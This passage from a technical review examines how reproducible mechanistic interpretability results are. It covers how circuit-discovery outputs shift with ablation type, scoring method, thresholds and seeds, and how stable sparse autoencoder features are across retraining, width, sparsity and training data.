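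Because positions are the same for every input of a given length, resample ablation replaces the positional information with an identical copy, and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge looks essential. Earlier work searched with resample ablation but treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, so its three algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the resample-ablation circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly, both in this model and in a second one that reverses a sequence.

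The same reasoning applies to IOI, where every prompt calls for a name. Mean ablation leaves intact the computation that predicts a name will come next, so the resulting circuit covers only the choice between names. An analyst who wants both computations should use zero ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining an optimal circuit requires specifying the ablation and the metric as well as the set of prompts.

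This argument is convincing for zero and mean ablation, where an analyst can say what each circuit leaves out. It is weaker for the order of averaging or the number of prompts used to compute a mean, since few analysts would say that these define the task. Miller and colleagues give one firm rule, that a circuit should be tested at the level at which the analyst described it. A circuit defined by edges should be tested with edge ablation, and a circuit defined at specific positions should be tested at those positions. For most other choices, they see no clearly correct option.

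### Seven settings of one family of methods

The studies so far held the circuit fixed. Méloux and colleagues reran the circuit search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct under seven settings, all from the EAP family. The scoring method was EAP, one of two versions of EAP-IG, or the average of the slopes at the clean and corrupted prompts. One version of EAP-IG moves in small steps between the two prompts, and the other between their internal activations. The settings also differed in how they combined scores across prompts (a sum or a median) and in what replaced the ablated activations (the corrupted prompt's activation, a mean, or a separate mean for each position).

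The table gives each circuit's number of edges and its Jaccard index with the median circuit, a central reference computed from all seven.

| Scoring, aggregation, replacement | Greater-Than | IOI | SVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted | 23 edges, 0.42 | 3 edges, 0.29 | 18 edges, 0.54 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, corrupted | 17 edges, 0.10 | 12 edges, 0.13 | 24 edges, 0.53 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), median, corrupted | 10 edges, 0.09 | 6 edges, 1.00 | 21 edges, 0.84 |
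| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean | 28 edges, 1.00 | 7 edges, 0.18 | 24 edges, 0.96 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, positional mean | 33 edges, 0.30 | 6 edges, 1.00 | 22 edges, 0.81 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, corrupted | 16 edges, 0.57 | 7 edges, 0.18 | 25 edges, 1.00 |
| Clean and corrupted slopes, sum, corrupted | 16 edges, 0.42 | 9 edges, 0.07 | 16 edges, 0.58 |

The lowest values, 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on Greater-Than, come from very small circuits, which differ a lot in proportion to their size but by few edges. On IOI, a six-edge and a nine-edge circuit share one edge. On Greater-Than, a 10-edge and a 28-edge circuit share three, and the index would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

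On each task, circuit error is nearly the same under six of the seven settings. It is 0.19 or 0.20 on Greater-Than and between 0.69 and 0.72 on IOI. The five IOI circuits with corrupted replacements range from 3 to 12 edges, but all have an error of 0.69 and the same KL divergence to two digits. These circuits are probably too small to do much, and an empty circuit would probably score about the same, so the similar errors are not good evidence that very different circuits work equally well.

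The errors are similar except with the positional mean, which raises the error to 0.41 on Greater-Than and 0.82 on IOI. On IOI, the positional-mean setting returned the same six edges as the median-aggregation setting, which has an error of 0.69. The gap of 0.13 therefore comes entirely from how the analyst tested the circuit.

The results for GPT-2 small are more informative because its IOI circuits have errors of only 0.10 to 0.14. Using the median instead of the sum, or mean activations instead of corrupted ones, left the 20-edge circuit unchanged. Switching EAP-IG from inputs to activations produced a five-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the 20-edge circuit.

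Méloux and colleagues also varied sampling, aggregation, ablation, scoring and pruning together on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Of the 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 94 appeared in at least 30% of circuits. The paper reports that seven edges appeared in more than 80% of circuits, but its list of frequencies shows four. The most common edge, from the eleventh MLP block to the output, appeared in 92%. Circuits found with different settings therefore share some edges, but far fewer than a typical circuit contains.

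In a separate experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The relative spread of the Jaccard index peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. They interpret the amplitude as part of the question being asked, since the components that pass on a small disturbance may differ from those that pass on a large one. However, the sweep seems to compare runs at the same amplitude, so it gives more direct evidence of how repeatability depends on noise than of whether weak and strong noise lead to different circuits. Their advice to report a sweep rather than one amplitude is sensible either way.

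### Switching to another discovery method

Changing the whole method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the slope in the score with a signal that conserves total attribution as it passes back through the layers. Across six tasks and five models, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23 when the units were heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they were single neurons. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

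This is partly because the methods favour different kinds of component. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits. These blocks appear in the circuits for nearly every task, so they raise the overlap between tasks but help little in understanding any one task. Still, an index of 0.23 is well above the value of about 0.05 expected for two random selections of a tenth of the components. Li and Subramani also found that their main conclusions held when they switched from zero to mean ablation, so a general finding about circuits can hold across methods even when the individual circuits change.

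*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rate texts, finding circuits with a version of EAP that tracks token positions. A second version changed only the backward pass, using the same kind of relevance signal as RelP. In Qwen2.5-7B, on the task of rating whether one sentence follows from another, the two versions' top 200 edges overlapped by 0.37. Circuits from two halves of the prompts overlapped by 0.65 to 0.70, and circuits from the original and a reworded instruction by 0.75. Changing how the method computes slopes therefore had a much larger effect than changing the data or the wording.

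ACDC's edges had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.02 to 0.05 with those of either gradient version. But Feldhus and colleagues could run ACDC on only ten prompt pairs, and so small a sample makes every method less reliable. On those ten pairs, the two gradient versions overlapped by 0.21 in Gemma-3-12B, against about 0.54 for the same tasks with all the prompts. The small sample therefore partly explains the very low agreement with ACDC. ACDC's overlap with the gradient versions was higher for components than for edges, at about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.30 in Gemma-3-12B.

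ACDC can also find different circuits when only the order in which it visits attention heads changes. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled that order within each layer on IOI and kept the threshold fixed. With resample ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 (about half) appeared in every run. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, of which 302 (about a seventh) appeared in every run.

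The training objective also affects how similar Edge Pruning's circuits are across seeds. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning to match the full model's probabilities over all tokens, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.34. When they trained it only to get the task right, the lowest index fell to 0.06, while average accuracy rose from 97% to 98.7%. They attribute the greater stability under the first objective to edges that preserve the rest of the output distribution and have little to do with IOI.

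### Seven choices crossed at once

Most of these experiments change one or two choices at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) crossed seven choices in a multiverse analysis, a design from psychology in which the researcher runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports all the results. Mahale published the plan before running the main experiment, which used the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

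The grid had seven discovery objectives, seven ablations, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds, where the seed selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and the runs used the library released by Miller and colleagues. Two ablations do not use corrupted prompts, so there were 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption, and 18,480 specifications in all. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits.

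The median pair of specifications had a Jaccard index of 0.04, and only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Mahale mainly wanted to know whether such differences would change what a company told a regulator. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation of how their systems work, so Mahale wrote fixed rules that turn each circuit into a short statement. In the main version, the rules classify each circuit as lying mostly in early, middle or late layers and as sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible statements.

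| Statement | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.09% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.48% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.69% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.47% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.31% |
| Middle layers, moderate | 3.74% |
| Middle layers, sparse | 3.56% |
| Middle layers, distributed | 1.19% |
| Early layers, moderate | 0.48% |

The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements. If statement $c$ has share $p_c$, two specifications both give it with probability $p_c^2$, so

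$$F = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2 = 1 - (0.4109^2 + 0.2848^2 + \dots + 0.0048^2) \approx 1 - 0.268 = 0.732.$$

This matches the reported 73.2%. The maximum with nine statements is 1 − 1/9 = 88.9%, reached only when all nine are equally common.

To see which choices matter most, Mahale calculated the flip rate among specifications that agree on one of them.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
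| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The choice of metric matters most, but two analysts who used the same metric would still report different statements more often than not. The seed hardly matters here, although resampling the prompts changed circuits considerably in the bootstrap experiments. These results are compatible because a coarse statement about layers and size can stay the same while many individual edges change. The seed's effect is also measured here alongside six larger sources of variation.

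### How circuit size distorts the totals

In Mahale's design, the analyst sets a circuit's size only indirectly, through the threshold and the other settings. Sizes range from 10 edges to 10,000, which is nearly a third of the network, and sixty per cent of the surviving circuits have one of those two sizes.

Differences in circuit size explain much of the low overlap. By the published size counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of all pairs. The Jaccard index of these pairs cannot exceed 0.04, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller. The median of 0.04 is therefore close to what the sizes alone would produce, and it does not show that the circuits have almost nothing in common.

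Circuit size also affects the statements. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. It was 27.1% if the statement mentioned only layers. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges give the same statement, which must be "early layers, distributed", because no other statement about distributed circuits is common enough to cover them. These circuits make up 87% of that statement's cases. The two most common statements, one putting the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers, could both be true of a single ranking of edges if its top 10 were mostly late edges and its top 10,000 mostly early ones. Mahale, however, says that the two statements contradict each other.

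The 27.5% figure, on the other hand, understates disagreement among smaller circuits. It includes circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which never disagree because they touch so many components that the statement hardly depends on which edges are included. Without them, the flip rate among circuits of equal size is about 45%, and "late layers, sparse" becomes the most common statement, with 44% of the remaining circuits. Analysts who want small circuits, as most do, would still often disagree about where the behaviour is located.

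The comparison with random circuits reverses for the same reason when size is held fixed. Discovered circuits then have a flip rate of 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes, so they do carry information. The advantage is clearest at 20 edges, where the rates are 34% and 66%. Over the whole grid, the random circuits look more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7%, but those with 1,000 edges or more touch all 156 heads and MLP blocks and always give the same statement.

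### A rule for filing explanations

Mahale proposes a test for whether an explanation is stable enough to file with a regulator. The company filing it lists every analytic choice a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes the rules for turning circuits into statements. It then runs all the specifications and calculates the share that give the most common statement. The explanation is filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if this share is at least $1 - \alpha$.

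Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance, which require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The IOI statement reached 41.1%. The best result, 72.9%, came from a version with only two possible statements. Both results were too low for any of the three tolerances.

The rule is practical because a regulator does not have to decide which analyst is right. Its serious weakness is that it favors vague explanations. Random circuits of 1,000 edges would pass with a share of 100%, and so would any set of rules that turned every circuit into the same sentence. The result also depends on how many versions of each choice the company lists, since adding five similar ablations would give that type of ablation more weight. The rule could help reject unstable explanations, but passing it should not count for much without a comparison with random circuits.

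The 73.2% figure comes from one model, one task and a single-author preprint. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The share of specifications discarded also varied widely between metrics. Comprehensiveness measures how much damage removing the circuit does, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. After the discards, 3,947 of the 3,960 comprehensiveness specifications remained, but only 877 of the sufficiency ones did. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The study omitted optimal ablation because the library does not include it. Mahale therefore calls the flip rate a lower bound, but adding options that mostly agree with the existing ones could also lower the rate.

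### Errors and changed questions

Getting a different result after changing a setting is evidence of error only if both settings were supposed to measure the same thing. The order in which ACDC visits the heads of a layer has no meaning, so if changing the order changes the circuit, the edges that differ are arbitrary. EAP, EAP-IG and the average of clean and corrupted slopes all estimate the effect of patching an edge. When they disagree, at least one estimate is poor, and in a small model an analyst can find out which by patching the edges and measuring the effect directly.

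Zero and mean ablation measure different effects, as do weak and strong noise. The mean effect across prompts also measures something different from the median, though analysts rarely say so. If an edge has a positive effect on 40% of prompts and none on the rest, its mean effect is positive and its median effect is zero, and both are correct. Applying two thresholds to the same ranking gives a smaller circuit contained in a larger one, so the two results don't conflict.

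ACDC and gradient methods such as EAP disagree partly because they measure different things. ACDC tests an edge after removing others, while EAP scores it with the whole network in place. If two edges back each other up, EAP can give both a low score, while ACDC will keep one of them. Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement this explains.

Changing the method can change the question being asked, and whether that excuses a different result also depends on what the analyst claimed. A zero-ablation experiment can't refute the claim that "with mean ablation on these templates, these edges are enough to choose the right name", because that claim only covers mean ablation. The claim that "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in its late layers" isn't limited to a particular ablation or threshold, so it should hold under any reasonable choice of them, but Mahale's results suggest that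 it doesn't.

Researchers do not always notice that they have answered different questions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about how neural networks learn group operations (a family of operations that includes addition on a clock face). In 2025, a third study found that both were partly correct but that their experimental methods made them impossible to compare. Until then, readers had no good way to tell whether one of them was simply wrong.

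Lan and colleagues call for shared guidelines, such as testing several sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary, though they warn that passing a checklist would not prove a study right. They propose a public platform where researchers can add replications and negative results to published work, but they have not yet tested whether researchers would use it. They also want tools that trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. This may be their most useful proposal for circuits, because readers could see whether two conflicting claims rest on different ablations, metrics or thresholds.

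## Retraining sparse autoencoders with new seeds and settings

Because SAE training starts from random weights, the simplest test of an SAE is to train it again on the same activations with a new seed and count how many of its features reappear.

Early results suggested that SAEs were stable across training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it tested only two seeds. Other early work on GPT-2 found that two runs shared more than 90% of their features. Those SAEs used ReLU and had fewer features than most later ones.

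### Two seeds, one dataset

In January 2025 Paulo and Belrose published much lower figures. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 8 billion tokens of the model's own training text. The runs differed only in their starting weights.

Their strict rule counts a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both match those of the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their features by this rule. The figure was 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 features on Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B.

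The cosines formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones. A feature for percent signs had a partner that also responded to percent signs, with a cosine of 0.75. A feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had no real counterpart. Its assigned partner had a cosine of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

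The country-name feature was still easy to interpret. A language model given only a written explanation of the feature could correctly tell whether it was active on a piece of text about 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Features that appeared in more runs had better explanations on average, but Paulo and Belrose found many exceptions. A clear explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature will reappear after retraining.

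They then trained seven more SAEs, for nine in total. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight of the other runs ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). About 35% were missing, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. Roughly a third almost never reappear, and the rest reappear in about two thirds of new runs on average (0.42/0.65).

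The share of features unique to one run fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some features would have no counterpart however many runs were added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

### The reappearance probability of a feature

Gerasimov and colleagues measured these differences directly. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, and chose one run as the anchor. For each anchor feature, with decoder direction $e_i^{(0)}$, they calculated the share of the other $N = 95$ runs that contained a similar direction:

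$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The expression in braces counts as 1 if run $k$ has at least one feature within the threshold and 0 otherwise. The result estimates the feature's reappearance probability, the chance that a newly trained SAE will contain a match for it.

The mean probability of a feature reappearing was about 0.75, but few features had a probability near that value. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. If every feature had a probability of 0.75, nearly all would have matched in 63 to 80 of the 95 runs. An analyst who picks a feature from a single SAE has probably picked one that would reappear in almost every run or almost none.

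Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in no more than four). Stable features were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. The two groups also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written explanations for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the explanation alone with an accuracy of 0.88. Unstable features also contribute little to the SAE's reconstruction, so losing them may matter less than one would expect from their number.

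### Why 30% and 75% are compatible

The mean reappearance probability is also the expected share of one SAE's features that a second run reproduces, which makes it the same kind of number as the 42% and 30% reported by Paulo and Belrose. Both studies used a cosine threshold of 0.7, so the threshold alone does not explain the gap between their results.

The studies differed in almost everything else. The 30% comes from a network with 8 billion parameters and an SAE eight times as wide as those trained on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues matched features using only the decoder, while Paulo and Belrose also required a match in the encoder, which can only lower the count. Using one-to-one rather than nearest-neighbour matching made almost no difference in either study.

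A third study, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), also includes Pythia-160M. It trained three SAEs with 12,288 features on the model's residual stream and compared only their decoder directions. It found that 67% of features had a match in both of the other runs, compared with 42% for Paulo and Belrose on the same model, so results can differ widely even when the network is the same. The two experiments differ in SAE width, location in the network, matching rule and amount of training, and nobody has varied these one at a time to measure each one's contribution.

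This makes "30% of SAE features are reproducible" a poor summary, and "75%" no better. Each figure describes one set of choices.

### Width

Changing an SAE's width, unlike changing its seed, changes the size of its dictionary. The SAE then has room for a different set of features, so some disagreement is inevitable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the source of Gerasimov and colleagues' 0.7 threshold, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller SAE had missed, and others could replace features it already had.

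A wider SAE therefore adds detail but also divides up what the smaller one captured differently. One broad feature in a small SAE may correspond to several specific ones in a large SAE. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it broke many of them into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If features can keep splitting, no width is obviously the right one, and a feature's absence from an SAE of another width does not mean that either SAE is wrong.

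Width also affects agreement between seeds. When Paulo and Belrose increased only the number of features, the share of features common to two runs fell. They concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale.

A less pessimistic explanation for at least part of this is that wider SAEs may disagree because they are less fully trained. A TopK SAE with 64 active features per token uses the average feature on 64/16,384 = 0.39% of tokens if it has 16,384 features, but on only 0.05% if it has 131,072. With the same training text, the average feature in the wider SAE is therefore trained on an eighth as many tokens.

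*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Liu trained SAEs of several widths on one layer of Pythia-410M. The narrowest had 1.3 times as many features as the activations have effective dimensions, and the widest had 10 times as many. Runs seemed to stop agreeing beyond a certain width, but this limit disappeared with enough training, and every width ended with a similarity between 4.3 and 4.7 times the chance level. This is an average over features, so there could still be a growing number of rare features that never match. The result also doesn't show whether training the widest SAEs for that long would be practical.

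### Sparsity and training length

Lim and colleagues varied sparsity and training length together. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the smaller Pythia-70M, using three seeds at each of three values of $k$, the number of features active at once. They compared the runs at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. A feature counted as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The table gives results at the end of training, and its second column shows the share of features active at least 100 times on 1.3 million test tokens.

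| $k$ | Features in regular use | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Agreement falls as $k$ rises, as Paulo and Belrose also found. The sharp drop at $k = 256$ is partly due to dead features, which made up 69% of the dictionary, but even among features in regular use, only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues also tried adjusting the threshold to each dictionary's level of similarity, which raised the matching rate at $k = 256$ to at most 15%, compared with at least 66% for the lower values of $k$.

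The setting of 256 is extreme, though. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so this SAE describes each activation with half as many features as dimensions. At that density, sparsity does little to determine which dictionary the SAE learns. The drop from 64% to 56% is a better guide to ordinary practice.

Longer training greatly increased the share of stable features at $k = 64$. Lim and colleagues set aside features that matched in only one of the other two runs and features that were rarely active. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. An SAE could therefore look unstable only because its training stopped early.

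The training text was in the same order for all three seeds, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Lim and colleagues suspect that the shared order makes the runs easier to match. If so, the published figures overstate how well runs would match if an analyst also reshuffled the text.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training several SAEs only to learn which features to trust is expensive. Lim and colleagues therefore tested whether measurements from one SAE could predict which of its features would return. They used six:

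- how often the feature is active
- how strongly it is active when it is
- how much the reconstruction suffers without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder offset
- its mean cosine with the ten nearest features in the same SAE, which they call neighbor crowding

They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing gives 0.5. At $k = 64$, the AUROC was 0.869 using all six measurements, 0.816 using crowding alone, and 0.610 using frequency alone.

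Frequency's weak relationship to stability is a little surprising, since other studies link the two. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features returned in every run and the rarest in none, but many features without a counterpart were active more often than those with one. Frequency probably predicts stability well for the most and least frequent features but poorly for those in between.

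Lim and colleagues were surprised to find that features with close neighbours returned more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to learn the isolated features, while a crowded region could be divided up in many ways. One possible explanation is that crowded regions hold important concepts, which many features represent in every run. Another is that some direction in a crowded region will always be close enough to pass the threshold, whether or not it is the same feature.

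Lim and colleagues tested the second explanation by comparing when matched features were active. The median correlation between a stable feature and its best match in another run was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matched features therefore seem to be the same, at least in which inputs they respond to.

A predictor that Lim and colleagues fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M as predictors fitted on those models. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.772 after they rescaled the measurements to suit that model, compared with 0.823 for a predictor fitted on GPT-2 small. Without rescaling, the Pythia-70M predictor scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. It also transferred poorly from early in training to late. The published scores leave out the hardest cases because Lim and colleagues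 excluded features that matched in only one of the other runs.

Even so, this looks like an easy way to flag doubtful features in an SAE that someone else has trained. It should not replace a second training run when a conclusion depends on a particular feature.

### How much data is enough

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied how many activations each SAE trained on while keeping its type and settings fixed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the share of features that had a strict match in the reference.

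| Network | SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction improved much sooner. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the network's ability to predict text survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. For one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.979 after 5 million tokens and 0.987 after 500 million. Someone watching only this score could reasonably stop training at 5 million tokens, when hardly any features were close to those of the reference.

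The features at 5 million tokens were still related to the reference. For two thirds of them in the Gemma BatchTopK SAE, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner, but the cosines were mostly too low to count as shared. The threshold matters a great deal at this stage. On Qwen3-8B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared 73% of its features with the reference at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. The threshold would matter little if most features were either close matches or poor ones, but many were in between.

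These runs probably all began from the same starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them both features have the same position in their dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). The order of features is arbitrary, so this would almost never happen between dictionaries of 16,000 or more features with independent starting weights. One of the two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, so similarity between the learned features does not explain the matching positions.

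Starting SAEs from the same random weights can inflate their agreement. Paulo and Belrose raised this problem about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind that all used one seed. Other researchers had matched features between its layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped. If the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared also started from the same weights, the table shows the effect of data alone, and a new seed would lower the figures further. The shared start might also inflate the figures for ReLU, since features that are almost never active stay close to their initial weights and would match for that reason.

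It is also unclear whether the cause is the amount of data or the number of training steps. The paper states that every budget had the same number of steps, but also that training used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. At that batch size, 5 million tokens are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. Ghosh and colleagues prove that smaller and larger samples eventually lead to the same features under certain conditions, including that the training objective has a single best dictionary. The experiments cannot show whether that condition holds.

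### An average similarity score

All these studies count features above a threshold. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, average the cosines instead. Their score is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $n$ features each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \left|\cos(a_i, a'_j)\right|,$$

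where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are decoder directions and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. Two identical dictionaries score 1, whatever order their features are in.

Average cosine similarity and the share of features above a cutoff can rank two results differently. If 60% of features have a cosine of 0.98 and the rest have 0.2, the average is 0.67 and 60% of features are above a cutoff of 0.7. If every feature has a cosine of 0.69, the average is slightly higher, but no features are above the cutoff.

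Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B. The types included Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly; Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size; and P-Anneal SAEs, which change the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
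|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Similarity again varies widely around the average. In the Pythia TopK SAEs, matched features that were active less than about twice per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51, while the most frequently active ones had a mean of 0.96. Song and colleagues also had a language model explain both features in a pair and rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58, about 83% of the total, averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

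TopK comes first and standard ReLU last on both networks. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, with ReLU SAEs agreeing more across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. They suggested that TopK's abrupt cut-off makes training more sensitive to its starting point. Ghosh and colleagues also found ReLU more stable than BatchTopK on all three networks.

Song and colleagues' choice of settings may explain much of the conflict. They tried six levels of sparsity for each type and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, the best TopK SAE had 20 active features, the fewest they tried. The best ReLU SAE had the strongest penalty they tried. It probably had far more active features, because Ghosh and colleagues got about 163 with the same software library and penalty at a nearby layer of the same network. Runs agree more when fewer features are active, at least for TopK, so the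 comparison probably favours TopK.

Dead features widen the gap because the ReLU SAEs had many, each of which lowers the average, while the TopK SAEs had few. Whether to count dead features depends on the purpose. They are a defect in a dictionary, but they don't show whether the features in use would reappear after retraining.

The evidence does not support a general ranking of SAE types. JumpReLU scores 0.49 on one network and 0.74 on the other, a larger gap than the one between most neighbouring types in the table. A researcher who needs stable features would do better to measure stability at the intended width and sparsity than to choose an SAE by its type.

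### What random dictionaries would score

An average cosine of 0.47 is weaker agreement than it sounds, because the chance baseline is above zero. Each feature is matched with the most similar of thousands of candidates, and that match will be somewhat similar by luck.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is approximately normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $F$ such values lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln F}$ standard deviations above the mean. For 16,384 features in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match therefore has a cosine of roughly

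$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 9.70}{768}} \approx 0.16.$$

This simple formula gives a slight overestimate; the true figure is closer to 0.14. Liu derived a more exact formula that came within 0.03% of the values measured on random dictionaries.

The cosine similarity expected by chance depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. Doubling the width to 32,768 features raises the estimate only from 0.159 to 0.165, while cutting the dimensions from 768 to 128 at the original width raises it to 0.39. A similarity well above chance in a large network may therefore be close to chance in a toy one.

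Chance similarity doesn't inflate counts of matches above 0.7 at ordinary dictionary sizes. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, no feature had a match at 0.7. Average scores do need to be corrected for chance. If chance is 0.16, the ReLU score of 0.47 on Pythia covers about 37% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, and the TopK score of 0.82 covers about 79%.

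Random directions may also be too weak a baseline, because they spread evenly over all the dimensions, while a network's activations may vary mostly within a smaller number. If the features of two SAEs lay in the same 100 dimensions but were otherwise unrelated, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in the other SAE would be around 0.4. It would routinely reach 0.7 only if the SAEs shared about 30 dimensions or fewer. The weak baseline is therefore a serious problem for average scores but a much smaller one for strict matches.

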